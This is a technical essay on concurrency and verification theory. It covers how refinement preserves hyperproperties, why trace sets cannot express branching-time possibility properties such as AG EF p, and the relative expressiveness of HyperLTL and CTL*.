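Attiya and Enea's equivalence needed a correction. *On Strong Observational Refinement and Forward Simulation* (Derrick, Doherty and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a shared counter that two threads each try to increase once. In the implementation, a thread loads the value and then tries to store the new one, and the store fails if the other thread has loaded the value in between. A scheduler can alternate the threads so that neither ever finishes, whereas with an atomic counter both must finish eventually. A forward simulation still exists, because it can match each failed attempt with no step of the atomic counter.

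Dongol, Schellhorn and Wehrheim (2022), in *Weak Progressive Forward Simulation is Necessary and Sufficient for Strong Observational Refinement*, explain that the original proof considered only finite traces. They restore the equivalence for infinite traces by adding a condition on progress. Whenever the old component matches a step of the new one by taking no step, some quantity that cannot decrease forever must decrease, unless the old component could itself run forever without responding.

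Strong linearizability is often difficult or impossible to achieve. Attiya (2025), in *Impossibility Results for Strong Linearizability*, reports that a queue for four or more processes, built from basic operations such as read, write and swap, cannot be strongly linearizable and also ensure that some operation always finishes, although linearizable queues of this kind exist. Compare-and-swap, a more powerful and more demanding hardware operation, is enough to build a strongly linearizable version of any object. Lahav and Shoham report a similar obstacle for registers that several computers simulate by exchanging messages.

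They get around this by comparing the real implementations with simpler registers that leave the same choices open, rather than with an atomic object. A hyperproperty proved with the simple register then carries over to the real one. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) extend this idea in *A Forward Simulation-Based Hierarchy of Linearizable Concurrent Objects*. For a queue, for example, they construct one object that can simulate an implementation exactly when the implementation is linearizable. By Attiya and Enea's theorem, any hyperproperty of finite runs that holds with this object also holds with every linearizable queue.

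Wang and colleagues also compare two real queues, using computer-checked proofs. The time-stamped queue can simulate the Herlihy-Wing queue, but not the other way round. Replacing the time-stamped queue with the Herlihy-Wing queue therefore preserves hyperproperties of finite runs, while the opposite replacement can break some of them, even though both queues are linearizable.

### Compilers

A compiler also replaces one system with another, and the compiled program may run next to hostile code. *Formalization of security* (2026), a survey, notes that the refinement used to define compiler correctness does not preserve security properties. Full abstraction, a well-known stronger criterion, requires that no surrounding code in the source language can tell two programs apart exactly when no surrounding code in the target language can tell their compiled versions apart. The survey cites a fully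 abstract compiler, due to Patrignani and Garg, that still lets a secret leak. Abate, Busi and Tsampas (2020), in *Fully Abstract and Robust Compilation and How to Reconcile the Two, Abstractly*, work out which hyperproperties full abstraction guarantees and find that they can be trivial or meaningless.

*Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (2018) set out criteria that mention hyperproperties directly. *Misquoted No More* (2026) proves the strongest of them for a tool that turns verified programs with input and output, written in the language F*, into code that can run alongside unverified code. In words, the criterion reads:

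```
For every target context C there is a source context D such that,
for every program P and every trace t,
C with compiled P can produce t  if and only if  D with P can produce t.
```

A context is the surrounding code, which may be an attacker's. The context D has the same role as the old scheduler in Attiya and Enea's definition, and a single D must account for all the traces of C. If each trace could have a different D, the criterion would guarantee only trace properties. The "if and only if" is also needed, because *Misquoted No More* notes that the implication from target to source alone preserves only the subset-closed hyperproperties, since the compiled program may have lost some traces. *SecRef* (2025) had proved the full criterion for F* programs that share mutable memory with unverified code.

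### Translating between models

The old and new systems often use different labels. For example, a specification may describe a queue where the program has an array. Clarkson and Schneider handle this with an interpretation function α, which translates each trace of the new system into the old system's terms. Applying α to every trace of the new system N gives a set α(N), which one can compare with the old system's trace set M.

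If α(N) equals M, the translated system has every hyperproperty that the old one had. If α(N) is only a subset of M, every subset-closed hyperproperty of the old system is still guaranteed. To preserve a condition on the trace distribution, the probabilities must also match, after adding up those of new traces that α maps to the same old trace. If a scheduler or an attacker can react during the run, the trace sets must agree for each way of reacting, and the old system's reactions must depend only on what has happened so far.

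All of this concerns the translated traces, and α can hide a leak. Suppose a program always prints 0 but pauses first if the secret is 1, and α leaves out pauses. The translated traces are those of a program that just prints 0, which is observationally deterministic, but anyone who times the original program can learn the secret. For observational determinism to hold of the new system itself, two runs must have the same public input exactly when their translations do, and likewise for public output.

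## Why can a set of traces not show whether an option stays open?

Two systems with the same set of traces satisfy the same hyperproperties. But one may keep an option open when the other does not, as an example with two doors shows.

### Two doors

Door A starts shut. At each step it can either open or stay shut, and once open it stays open. Door B works the same way, except that it can also jam, and then it stays shut forever. The model labels each state only "shut" or "open", so the jammed state has the same label as the ordinary shut one.

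```
Door A:   s → s, o          o → o
Door B:   s → s, o, j       o → o       j → j

Labels:   s = shut      j = shut      o = open
```

A run of door A either stays in s forever or moves to o after some number of steps, which gives these traces:

- shut forever
- shut for n steps and then open forever, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on

Door B has all of these traces because it can make every move that door A can. Its only other runs enter j and stay there. They all produce "shut forever", which door A can produce too, so the two trace sets are equal.

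"Opening is always possible", or AG EF open, holds for door A. Its only reachable states are s, from which it can open in one step, and o, where it is already open. The formula fails for door B, which can reach j in one step, because no path leads from j to an open door. The two doors have the same trace set but the formula holds for only one of them, so AG EF open is not a hyperproperty. The doors are not bisimilar, however, because door A's only shut state, s, can open in one step and j cannot.

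The early and late drinks machines would not have worked as an example here, because "coffee is always possible" holds for both. The early machine may commit to tea, but it then returns to idle and may serve coffee to the next customer. The machines differ only on whether coffee can come immediately after the coin.

### Three meanings of "possible"

A trace set gives some information about what a system can reach. "The door can open" has at least three meanings, and the trace set determines whether it is true under two of them.

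- Opening is possible at the start if some trace contains "open".
- Opening is possible after every history if any finite beginning of a trace can continue, within the trace set, so that the door is open then or later.
- Opening is possible from every state if every reachable state has a path to an open one.

For a trace set T and a fact p, the definitions are:

```
at the start:          some t in T has p at some position

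after every history:   for every t in T and every position n,
                       some u in T agrees with t up to n
                       and has p at n or later

from every state:      AG EF p
```

Possibility at the start and possibility after every history are hyperproperties because their definitions mention only traces, so two trace-equivalent systems cannot differ on either. HyperLTL can express possibility at the start as ∃t. F open_t. Possibility after every history has no direct translation, because the choice of u depends on the position n as well as on t, and HyperLTL formulas place all trace quantifiers before any temporal operators.

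Neither kind of possibility is a trace property. A door painted on a wall has only one trace, "shut forever". Door A also has that trace, so any trace property that holds for door A holds for the painted door, which cannot open in any sense. For the same reason, refinement can remove both kinds of possibility by dropping all the traces in which the door opens.

Here are the results for four doors, including a version of door B whose warning light changes the label to "jammed" when the door jams.

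| System | Possible at the start | Possible after every history | Possible from every state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door A | yes | yes | yes |
| Door B | yes | yes | no |
| Door B with a warning light | yes | no | no |
| Painted door | no | no | no |

If p can be reached from every state, it can also be reached after every history. Any history is produced by some run, and there is a path to p from the state that run has reached. The run up to that state, followed by the path, is another run of the same system, and its trace extends the history and reaches p.

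The converse fails because one history can fit several states. After "shut, shut", door B may be in s or in j. The trace set shows that the door can still open from at least one of these states, whereas AG EF open requires that it can open from both. Only the second condition needs branching time. The warning light removes the difference between the two conditions by giving the jammed state its own label.

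### What Lamport proved in 1980

Computer scientists have argued since about 1980 over whether they need branching time. Lamport (1980) compared linear and branching time in *“Sometime” is Sometimes “Not Never”*. In linear time, only one future will happen, so anything that is not "never" true will be true sometime. In branching time, "not never" means only that it is true at some point in some possible future. In a later note on the paper, he illustrates the difference with everyday speech. "It doesn't always rain" means that at some point the rain stops, but "the program doesn't always produce the right answer" means that it might produce a wrong one.

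He proves that linear-time logic cannot express "not never" in the branching sense by comparing two sets of runs, where a run may begin in any state. Here is his proof restated for a door with one shut state and one open state.

1. In the smaller set, an open door stays open forever and a shut door stays shut forever.
2. The larger set adds one run, in which a shut door opens at the next step and then stays open.
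3. "From every state, some run reaches an open door" is true of the larger set and false of the smaller one.
4. Any linear-time formula that holds on every run in the larger set also holds on every run in the smaller one, so none can be equivalent to the statement in step 3.

Emerson and Halpern replied in 1986 in *“Sometimes” and “Not Never” Revisited*. They accepted Lamport's proofs but objected to his models. He wanted a system's future to depend only on its current state, but his conditions did not guarantee this. In the larger set above, a shut door can open after exactly one step or never. A door that has stayed shut for one step is in the same state as before, so it should still be able to open, but the set contains no run "shut, shut, open". Emerson and Halpern therefore also required fusion closure, which means that if two runs pass through the same state, the system can follow one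 of them up to that state and the other from there on.

They then proved the result again with a diagram that meets this condition. In its first state, p is false, and the system can either stay there or move to a second state, where p is true. Deleting the second state leaves only the loop on the first. "On some path, eventually p" is true of the first state before the deletion and false afterwards, but any linear-time formula that held on all the original runs still holds on all the remaining ones. The two diagrams correspond to door A and the painted door.

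Both proofs show that possibility is not a trace property. Because they compare systems with different trace sets, they do not show whether the whole trace set could determine it. The trace set does determine EF p, which means only that p is possible from the start. Lamport defined a state as an assignment of true or false to the basic facts, so two states with the same label are the same state, and the pair of doors A and B cannot arise in his models.

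Emerson and Halpern disagreed with Lamport mainly about what followed. He had concluded that linear time suits concurrent programs better, because only one of a program's possible runs actually happens. They agreed that linear time is generally adequate for checking an existing program, where an engineer wants to know what holds on every run. But a specification for a program that nobody has written yet may need to insist that certain runs exist. Their example is a process that serves a computer terminal. Whenever it is idle, three things should be true:

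```
EG idle   and   EF trying   and   A(G idle or F trying)
```

A process that handles typed characters must be able to stay idle forever, in case nobody types. It must also be able to receive a character and try to enter the section of code that handles it. On every path, it must do one or the other. A linear-time specification can express only this last requirement, which a degenerate program could satisfy by never letting a process stay idle. Emerson and Halpern used CTL* to write requirements like these.

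### Proving that something stays possible

Lamport (1998) returned to the question in *Proving Possibility Properties* and defined "always possibly p" without branching. It holds if every finite beginning of a permitted behaviour can be extended to a permitted behaviour in which p becomes true. No linear-time formula has this meaning for all systems, but Lamport constructs one for each system by including the system's specification in the formula. The formula can then refer to behaviours other than the one under consideration.

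His proof method uses the closure of a specification, which is the set of behaviours whose finite beginnings can each be continued in a way that satisfies the specification. For example, the specification "the door starts shut and eventually opens for good" rules out the behaviour in which the door stays shut forever. The closure includes that behaviour, because after any finite wait the door could still open for good.

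To prove that p is always possible, one describes a way of continuing that makes p happen infinitely often, then shows that the system can switch to it after any finite history. In terms of closure, requiring p to happen infinitely often must not exclude any finite beginning. Lamport proves that the system can always make this switch if the new way of continuing uses only steps the system could take anyway, together with suitable conditions that those steps keep happening.

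His example is a system with two counters, x and y, which both start at 0. At each step the system either changes x by 1 in either direction or, if x is 0, changes y by 1 in either direction. He proves that y = 17 is always possible with this recipe:

1. If x is not 0, move it one step closer to 0.
2. If x is 0 and y is not 17, move y one step closer to 17.

For instance, if x is 5 and y is −3, the recipe takes 5 steps to bring x to 0 and 20 more to bring y to 17. The system doesn't have to follow the recipe and may increase x forever. Then y never reaches 17, even though the system could have switched to the recipe at any point.

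The method is also complete in a limited sense. If p is always possible, and one can prove every true statement about single steps, then one can find a proof of this form.

Hiding a variable can change whether a system satisfies a possibility property that doesn't mention that variable, although Lamport says in an aside that it never does. Suppose Door B's specification has a variable that records the jam. While the variable is visible, a history in which the door has jammed cannot continue to an open door, so opening is not always possible. When the variable is hidden, the same history becomes "shut, shut", which can continue to an open door, so the property holds. Lamport's mistake does not affect his proofs, which keep all the variables visible.

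### Machine closure

The same idea can test whether a specification makes sense. Specifications often combine a safety property S, which lists the permitted steps, with a condition L on what must eventually happen. In *Fairness and Hyperfairness*, Lamport (2000) calls the pair machine closed if every finite sequence that satisfies S can continue to an infinite one that satisfies both S and L. A system that keeps to S then never reaches a point from which it cannot satisfy L.

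Let S be a door's permitted moves and L the condition that it eventually opens. The pair is machine closed for door A but not for door B, because door B's state sequence s, j obeys S but cannot be extended to satisfy L. If we look only at labels, door B also passes, because the same sequence has the labels "shut, shut", which can be extended to satisfy L.

Lamport argues that any specification of a real implementation should be machine closed, and he defines a fairness condition as any L that is machine closed with S. By this definition, a rule that a lock must admit processes in their order of arrival is not a fairness condition when S lets a later arrival enter first. A finite history in which this happens has no continuation that satisfies the rule.

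Lamport's definition of possibility had changed by *A Science of Concurrent Programs* (2025), where he calls p "always eventually possible" if a state satisfying p is reachable from every reachable state, which is AG EF p. To prove this, one finds a fairness condition under which p must happen infinitely often. Because a fairness condition excludes no finite history, every reachable state lies on some fair run, and that run later reaches p. No such proof exists for door B, because any fairness condition must allow some run that continues after the door jams, and the door never opens on any such run.

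### A check on the model or a demand on the system?

Lamport developed these methods even though he thinks possibility is never a requirement on a system. In a note on *Proving Possibility Properties*, he says it isn't interesting to know that a system might produce the correct answer. One wants to know that it will never produce a wrong answer and will eventually produce an answer. In his view, people often turn to possibility because they cannot express in their logic that something must happen, so they settle for showing that it might.

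He considers the requirement that it be possible for a bank's customer to withdraw money from a cash machine. He replies that it is possible for him to get money out of a machine without even having an account, if a medium-sized meteorite hits it. A path can exist without a given person being able to take it. The customer really wants a guarantee that the machine will pay if she presses the right buttons.

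Lamport does see a use for possibility in checking models. After learning that Bob Kurshan regularly verified possibility properties with a model checker, he concluded that they can reveal mistakes in a specification. A model of a customer and a cash machine is wrong if the customer can never press a button. A model with real time is probably wrong if time can get stuck. In an example from his 2025 book, a process must act within a certain delay after an event but must also wait longer than that delay, so the clock in the model can never pass the deadline.

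Even a weak check helps, because a program that does nothing satisfies most safety properties. If a model checker reports that two processes are never in their critical sections together, Lamport advises checking that a process can enter its critical section at all. The engineer can ask the tool whether "no process is ever in its critical section" always holds. If it does not, some process can enter.

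Lamport's translation of possibility into a conditional promise works well for some options. Suppose the models of the two doors also record pushes, and a push always opens an ordinary shut door but does nothing to a jammed one. Door B can then produce the trace "shut, push, shut, shut, …", which door A cannot. "After every push, the door opens" is a trace property that holds for door A and fails for door B. But this works only if the model lets someone push a jammed door. Otherwise every trace satisfies the promise, even though door B can jam.

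A person may also want an undo command even if she never uses it. Two trace properties are enough to secure this option, provided that the labels record when the program offers the command. The program must always offer undo, and whenever the user chooses it, her last change must disappear. Lamport points out that requiring an action to always be available immediately is a safety property. So he is right that no separate possibility requirement is needed for a single known button that the system must obey.

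Leaving a building is harder to translate. A visitor may want some way out at every moment, without caring which. The staff can lock any exit as long as she can still get to another. "If she takes the east stairs, she gets out" is too strong, because it forbids the staff to lock the east stairs. A recipe with a route for every situation, like the one Lamport writes for the counters, could come with a promise that it will work, but it would have to change whenever the staff chose different exits to lock, even though the visitor's requirement stayed the same. The formula AG EF outside expresses that requirement without naming a route. Some reward designs for learning agents, such as reachability penalties and modal tasks, have a similar purpose.

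### The phone that may fail but must not be doomed

Van Glabbeek and Voorhoeve challenge Lamport's view most directly in *Liveness, Fairness and Impossible Futures*, using the example of Pete's mobile phone, which lets him redial a number until he gets through. According to the manual, any attempt may fail or succeed. But a bug can corrupt the phone's data while he is redialling, after which every attempt fails. When Pete complains, a certification company replies that it has checked the phone against the manual and found the two equivalent. The company used ready simulation, a relation that is finer than trace equivalence but still misses the bug.

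Pete requires only that each call could still connect when he dials, so "if he dials, he gets through" is too strong. Van Glabbeek and Voorhoeve call such requirements AGEF properties. An AGEF property is defined by a history and a set of desired continuations, and it holds if every state the system could be in after that history allows at least one of those continuations. For Pete, the history is any number of failed attempts, and the desired continuation is an attempt that connects.

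A defender of Lamport might suggest a different promise, that Pete will eventually get through if he keeps redialling. This does not strictly hold for the phone in the manual, since his attempts could all fail. It does hold if we assume fairness, which means that a run cannot forever avoid an outcome that stays reachable throughout. The promise still fails for the buggy phone, because success becomes unreachable once the data is corrupt. The same assumption separates the two doors. It removes "shut forever" from the traces of door A, where opening always stays possible, but not from those of door B, which cannot open once it has jammed.

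Van Glabbeek and Voorhoeve prove that, under this assumption, any guarantee of an eventual outcome is equivalent to a collection of AGEF properties. Lamport's book uses fairness to prove possibility, but Van Glabbeek and Voorhoeve prefer to check possibility directly, because the result then doesn't depend on whether the system is fair. The assumption is also doubtful when a person makes the choices. Someone who never wants to open door A will leave it shut forever, but may still care that it could open.

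In any case, the promise of eventual success does not capture what Pete wants. Suppose that frantic redialling can sometimes repair the corrupted data. Success then always stays reachable, so under the fairness assumption the buggy phone also connects him eventually if he keeps trying. But some of his attempts are still doomed when he makes them, and the manual led him to expect that none would be. The phone itself must therefore make success possible on each attempt.

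It is a weak requirement, however. Lamport objects in his 2025 book that knowing something might happen, without knowing how likely it is, is almost useless in practice. A phone that connected one attempt in a billion would meet Pete's requirement and still be useless to him. A good phone therefore needs more than the possibility of connecting, but a phone without that possibility is faulty whatever the probabilities of its other outcomes.

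### How much branching an option needs

Bisimilarity preserves AG EF p, but it also preserves many distinctions unrelated to options. Van Glabbeek and Voorhoeve study a coarser relation that preserves exactly the AGEF properties. Two systems are equivalent under this relation if they have the same impossible futures. An impossible future is a history paired with a set of continuations, where the system may be in a state after that history that allows none of them. For example, the history "shut, shut", paired with the set of all continuations in which the door opens, is an impossible future of door B but not of door A.

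Their results also show how little the alternatives preserve. They consider relations that continue to hold when one connects both systems to the same surroundings or hides the same actions from outside, and they find only four cases:

| What the relation preserves | Example |
|---|---|
| All AGEF properties | Weak bisimilarity, a form of bisimilarity that ignores internal steps |
| Only those that an outside test can check | Fair testing equivalence |
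| Only safety properties | Trace equivalence |
| None, apart from trivial ones | A version of failures equivalence that ignores what follows an endless internal loop |

An outside test can check an AGEF property only if each desired continuation is a single visible action. Pete's continuation has two actions, trying and then connecting. Once the phone has begun an attempt, that attempt may already be certain to fail, and fair testing cannot always distinguish such a phone from one that had no chance of connecting before he tried. Under fair testing, the phone that can repair its own data is therefore equivalent to the one in the manual.

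## When does the difference between the two classes disappear?

Doors A and B show that a trace set may not determine whether an option stays open, because one history can lead to several states. If the labels so far always determine the current state in each of two systems, and the systems have the same trace set, then they are bisimilar, and the trace set also determines which options stay open.

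### When the history fixes the state

A system is label-deterministic if every history, meaning every finite beginning of a trace, leads to exactly one state. In other words, no reachable state has two next states with the same label. Most of the literature calls such a system "deterministic", but it can still have many futures. Door A is label-deterministic even though it may open at any step or never, because the next label always identifies the next state. Door B is not, because its ordinary shut state can lead either to itself or to the jammed state, and both are labelled "shut".

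If two label-deterministic systems M and N have the same trace set, they are bisimilar. One can prove this by pairing a state of M with a state of N whenever some history leads to both.

1. The two starting states form a pair. All the traces begin with the same label, and that one-label history leads to both.
2. Paired states carry the same label, which is the last one in their shared history.
3. Suppose history h leads to s in M and to t in N, and M can step from s to s′, which has label a. Every state has a successor, so this run can go on forever, and "h, then a" begins one of M's traces. N has the same traces, so some run of N also begins with "h, then a". After h, that run must be in t, because h leads nowhere else in N. So t has a next state t′ with label a. The history "h, then a" leads to both s′ and t′, so they form a pair.
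4. The same argument with M and N exchanged matches every step of N.

The proof fails for the two doors at step 3. The history "shut, shut" pairs door A's shut state with door B's jammed state, and door A can then open. Door B also has a run that opens after "shut, shut", but that run passes through its ordinary shut state, so the jammed state has no matching step. Door A is label-deterministic and door B is not, which shows that both systems must meet the condition.

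For deterministic systems, all the relations in van Glabbeek's spectrum, from trace equivalence to bisimilarity, coincide. The result goes back to David Park, who introduced bisimulation. Vaandrager (1991), in *Determinism → (event structure isomorphism = step sequence equivalence)*, already called it well known that trace equivalence and bisimilarity coincide for these systems.

Engelfriet (1985) proved a more general version in *Determinacy → (observation equivalence = trace equivalence)*, which allows a history to lead to several states as long as they are all equivalent. A late drinks machine with a second, identical coin state still qualifies, but the early machine does not, because its two coin states are not equivalent. Engelfriet also showed that the condition is the same whether "equivalent" means trace-equivalent or observation-equivalent, a relation close to bisimilarity. So it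 is enough to check that all the states a history can lead to have the same future traces.

Two label-deterministic systems with the same trace set must therefore agree on every property that bisimilarity preserves. So among these systems, every branching-time property is a hyperproperty. One can rebuild such a system from its traces, up to bisimilarity, by making each history a state and letting each step add one label.

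For options, this means that "possible after every history" and "possible from every state" are equivalent, so Lamport's 1998 and 2025 definitions of possibility agree on these systems. Trace equivalence is also easier to check, because partition refinement can decide it quickly.

### Adding a label

A warning light that labels the jammed state makes door B label-deterministic. Door B can now produce the trace "shut, jammed, jammed, …", which door A cannot, so the two trace sets differ. The formula AG EF open uses only the label "open", so it means the same as before. But we can now tell from door B's trace set that the formula fails, because no trace that begins "shut, jammed" ever reaches "open".

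Any system can be repaired in the same way, by adding each state's name to its label. Two different next states then always have different labels, so the system is label-deterministic, and its new trace set determines all its branching-time properties. It even determines some properties that bisimilarity doesn't preserve. For example, "has exactly four reachable states" becomes a hyperproperty, because one can count the names that appear in the traces.

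Often a much smaller addition is enough. In Finkbeiner and Rabe's example of three processes, the safe system, whose scheduler fixes the order in advance, has the same traces as the leaky one. Suppose the model also records at the start which order the scheduler has fixed, or that it has fixed none. A HyperLTL formula can then separate the two systems by requiring any two traces with the same starting record to have the same output. The safe system satisfies this formula because the order determines the output, while the leaky one violates it because all its traces start with "no order fixed" and their outputs differ.

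A hyperproperty remains a hyperproperty when we add labels to the traces. If we erase the extra labels from every trace, we get the old trace set back, so the new trace set determines everything that the old one did. For privacy, the formula should still compare only what the observing neighbours can see, which excludes the extra labels, because recording a secret in the labels does not reveal it to them.

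### Two papers that seem to disagree

Clarkson and Schneider write that hyperproperties "model branching-time predicates for a given state". They also take a security condition from Focardi and Gorrieri, which uses a form of bisimilarity to compare what public users can see, and express it as a hyperproperty.

Finkbeiner, Rabe and Sánchez (2013), who introduced the logic now known as HyperCTL*, write that its expressiveness "exceeds the original definition of hyperproperties". They count that definition as a linear-time notion because it is built on sequences. In HyperCTL*, by contrast, a quantifier in the middle of a formula starts a new path from the state that the current run has reached. For example, one can write AG EF open as

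```
∀s. G ∃t. F open_t
```

where t branches off from s at each position in turn. The two doors show that this formula is not a hyperproperty, although it is just the sort of branching-time condition that Clarkson and Schneider say hyperproperties can model.

The two papers put different things into a trace. For Clarkson and Schneider, a trace is a sequence of states, and a state may contain as much information as the modeller likes. When they encode a transition system with labelled steps, each element of a trace is a pair:

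```
(current state, label of the step taken from it)
```

In HyperLTL, a trace contains only labels. Clarkson and colleagues explain that, unlike a trace, a path in HyperCTL* includes a state in every element. So a HyperCTL* path is much like what Clarkson and Schneider had called a trace.

If the traces contain states, we can find every future of door B's jammed state by taking the traces that pass through it and dropping everything before it. None of these futures contains "open", so we can tell from the trace set that AG EF open fails. If the traces contain only labels, we can't tell which of them pass through the jammed state.

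Each paper's claim therefore holds for its own kind of trace. Clarkson and Schneider had anticipated the objection. They mention that Focardi and Gorrieri found bisimulation-based definitions more expressive than trace-based ones, but reply that this difference depends on an "impoverished notion of state" in which traces contain only labels.

Their own example of a branching-time condition, "some run terminates", does not need the richer states, because it concerns only what is possible from the start, which the labels already determine. Formulas such as AG EF p do need the richer states, because these formulas also concern what is possible from later states.

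### Changing the model

A value can thus change class while the world stays the same. Suppose a building manager models door B with the warning light, and a colleague later removes the "jammed" label so that the model records only "shut" and "open". The jammed state is still in the diagram and AG EF open is still false, but the trace set no longer shows that the door can jam. The value was a hyperproperty under the old labels but needs branching time under the new ones.

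This matters to anyone who checks a new model by comparing its traces with those of the old one. Equal trace sets guarantee that both models offer the same options when the traces use the detailed labels and both models are label-deterministic, but not when the traces use the coarse labels.

Merging states can have the same effect. Suppose a drinks machine displays "tea next" or "coffee next" before the coin goes in. The display determines which state follows the coin, so the history always determines the state. If a modeller merges the two display states into a single idle state, the model becomes the early machine. The trace set then no longer determines whether both drinks are available after the coin, so answering that question requires branching time.

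Merging states can also hide the problem completely. If we merge door B's ordinary shut state with its jammed state, the merged state can stay shut or open, and the model becomes identical to door A's. AG EF open is then true, and no formula in any logic, checked on the merged model, can reveal the mistake. Merging bisimilar states is always safe because they satisfy the same branching-time properties. For other mergers, researchers who build models for learning agents often keep the original states as hidden states and let the agent observe only the merged state.

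### Full and partial observation

A Markov decision process is a standard model of an agent's surroundings. The agent chooses an action in each state, and the state and action together set the probabilities of the next state. If the process is fully observed, meaning the agent can see the state, then labels that record the state and the last action make it label-deterministic, even when its transitions are random. The trace set therefore determines all its branching-time properties.

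In a partially observed process, the agent receives only an observation, which several states may share. If the labels record observations and actions, one history can lead to several states, and the two classes differ again. In *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Castro and Panangaden compare bisimulation with a form of trace equivalence, under which two states are equivalent if every sequence of actions gives the same probabilities of observation sequences from both. They show that the relationship between the two equivalences depends on how much of the state is hidden and in what way.

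Removing the randomness from each step does not make the difference disappear. *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* (Armstrong, 2018) proves that, for any finite number of turns, every partially observed process has a deterministic counterpart whose only uncertainty is in its initial state. No agent can tell the two processes apart through its actions and observations.

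A late drinks machine chooses each drink by a fair coin toss. For the next three customers, a deterministic counterpart draws a hidden list of three drinks at the start, from eight equally likely lists, and then follows it. Each customer still has an even chance of coffee. But after a customer inserts a coin, both drinks are possible in the late machine and only one is possible in the counterpart. The counterpart's steps are deterministic, yet it is not label-deterministic, because the first customer's "idle, coin" fits all eight lists. No customer could tell from using the machine which of the two she had.

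An agent can also summarise its history as a belief, which assigns a probability to each hidden state. The history fixes the belief, so a model that uses beliefs as its states is label-deterministic. However, this changes the question. Suppose that at each step door B's ordinary shut state stays as it is with probability 1/2, opens with probability 1/4 and jams with probability 1/4. If the door is still shut after n steps, the probability that it has not jammed is

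```
2 / (2ⁿ + 1)
```

This is 2/3 after one step and about 0.002 after ten. It never reaches zero, so opening always remains possible in the belief model, even when the door has almost certainly jammed. Someone who wants to get out needs to know whether the door can actually open, but the belief model represents whether it might still open as far as the agent knows.

If every step in a finite system's diagram has a fixed positive probability, the exact trace distribution determines whether AG EF p holds, without new labels. If p stays reachable from every state, then p happens infinitely often with probability 1. If the system can reach a state from which p is impossible, it does so with positive probability, and p then never happens again. With the probabilities above, door B stays shut forever with probability 1/2, while door A eventually opens with probability 1 if it has any fixed positive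 chance of opening at each step.

This doesn't extend to every branching-time property. If the early and late drinks machines both choose by tossing a fair coin, they have the same trace distribution, but they still differ in what is possible after the customer has paid.

### The cost of labelling everything

If adding state names to the labels turns every branching-time property into a hyperproperty, one might want to do it always. The trouble is that trace equivalence then distinguishes too much. Suppose someone redraws door A and calls its states 1 and 2 instead of s and o:

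| What the labels record | Doors A and B | Door A and the redrawn copy |
|---|---|---|
| shut or open | same traces | same traces |
| shut, open or jammed | different traces | same traces |
| the name of the state as well | different traces | different traces |

The labels in the second row distinguish two systems exactly when the systems differ in a way somebody cares about. Labels with state names also distinguish diagrams that differ only in the identity of their nodes, which Van Glabbeek remarks one virtually never needs to do.

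Every hyperproperty is still guaranteed to survive a replacement with the same trace set, but hardly any real replacement then qualifies. Two versions of a program that store the same number in different parts of memory would already have different trace sets. Although equality of trace sets depends on the names of the states, a single hyperproperty can be defined so that it does not depend on them. Clarkson and Schneider's version of the bisimulation-based security condition, for example, accepts the traces of any system that meets the condition, whatever its states are called.

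Extra labels also make a model harder to use. Wolfe, in a doctoral dissertation on reducing partially observed decision processes, gives the example of a robot footballer that can ignore the noise and movement of the spectators. If a model recorded whether each of just ten spectators was sitting or standing, it would need 1,024 versions of every position on the field. Castro (2011), in *On Prediction and Planning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, also notes that a larger set of observations provides more information but makes the problem more complex. He proposes letting the designer choose a subset of the observations for planning and learning.

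To avoid adding unnecessary labels, a modeller can start with the facts that the value mentions and run partition refinement on the diagram. If a state has two next states with the same label that end up in different groups, a new label should separate them. For door B, only the jammed state needs a new label. The method finds only differences already in the diagram, so a modeller who doesn't know that the door can jam will draw door A and find nothing to add.

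## Can the logics of one class express the properties of the other?

Every hyperproperty is also a branching-time property, because bisimilar systems have the same trace set and therefore agree on every hyperproperty. The logics are not nested in the same way. CTL* can distinguish any two finite systems that are not bisimilar, but it can't express observational determinism, which has one of the simplest HyperLTL formulas.

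A logic may be able to distinguish any two systems that differ in a property without being able to express the property itself. Suppose one finite system is observationally deterministic and another is not. They cannot be bisimilar, so some CTL* formula holds for the first and fails for the second. But different pairs of systems may need different formulas, and expressing the property requires a single formula that holds for every observationally deterministic system and fails for all others.

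### Why no CTL* formula works

The formula AG (AX a ∨ AX ¬a) does not guarantee that all traces agree on the output a, because it only requires the immediate successors of each state to agree. Suppose a system forks at the start into two branches, and a is true only at step 2 on one branch and only at step 3 on the other. The two states just after the fork both lack a, and neither branch forks again, so the formula holds even though the traces differ. A longer formula could look ten steps ahead, but it would not detect a difference that first appears at step 11.

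Finkbeiner and Rabe use this weakness in a proof. Suppose a CTL* formula φ expresses observational determinism for systems with one output, a, and no public input.

1. For each i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, let Kᵢ be a system with a single path, on which a is true at step i and at no other step. Each Kᵢ has only one trace, so it is observationally deterministic and satisfies φ.
2. For each system, take the state it reaches after one step and list which subformulas of φ hold there. Only one path leads on from that state, so even the subformulas that describe paths are simply true or false. If φ has n subformulas, there are at most 2ⁿ different lists. Since there are infinitely many systems, two of them, Kᵢ and Kⱼ, must have the same list.
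3. Merge Kᵢ and Kⱼ at the root. The merged system has one starting state, from which it can follow either the rest of Kᵢ or the rest of Kⱼ.
4. The starting state has the same label as before. It now has two next states, but the same subformulas hold at both, so "on some path" and "on all paths" give the same results as they did in Kᵢ. The merged system therefore satisfies φ.
5. But the merged system has two traces, one with a at step i and one with a at step j, so it is not observationally deterministic. So φ cannot exist.

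Clarkson and colleagues trace the problem to how CTL* handles its quantifiers. A formula can begin "on all paths, on all paths", but the second quantifier replaces the path the first picked, so the rest of the formula can't compare the two. Engineers can get around this by self-composition, building a new system that runs two copies of the original side by side. Each path of the new system contains two paths of the original, so an ordinary formula can compare them. This works for observational determinism, but Clarkson and colleagues doubt that it works for requirements such as generalized noninterference, which need both "for every" and "for some".

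In the other direction, HyperLTL cannot express AG EF open, because doors A and B have the same traces. So neither logic contains the other, but both can express EF open and every LTL condition.

### Linking histories that look alike

The μ-calculus, a logic with recursive definitions, is more expressive than CTL*. Alur, Černý and Chaudhuri point out in *Model Checking on Trees with Path Equivalences* that it still cannot express secrecy because, like CTL*, it cannot relate distinct paths. They address this by adding information to the model.

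The method first unfolds the state diagram into a tree in which each node stands for one history. The tree is necessary because an observer remembers what she has seen, and several histories can lead to the same state. For each observer, the method then adds an edge between any two nodes whose histories look the same to her. Formulas can refer to nodes connected by these edges as well as to nodes later in time. AI p means that p holds at every node that looks the same to the observer as the current one, and EI p means that p holds at one or more of them.

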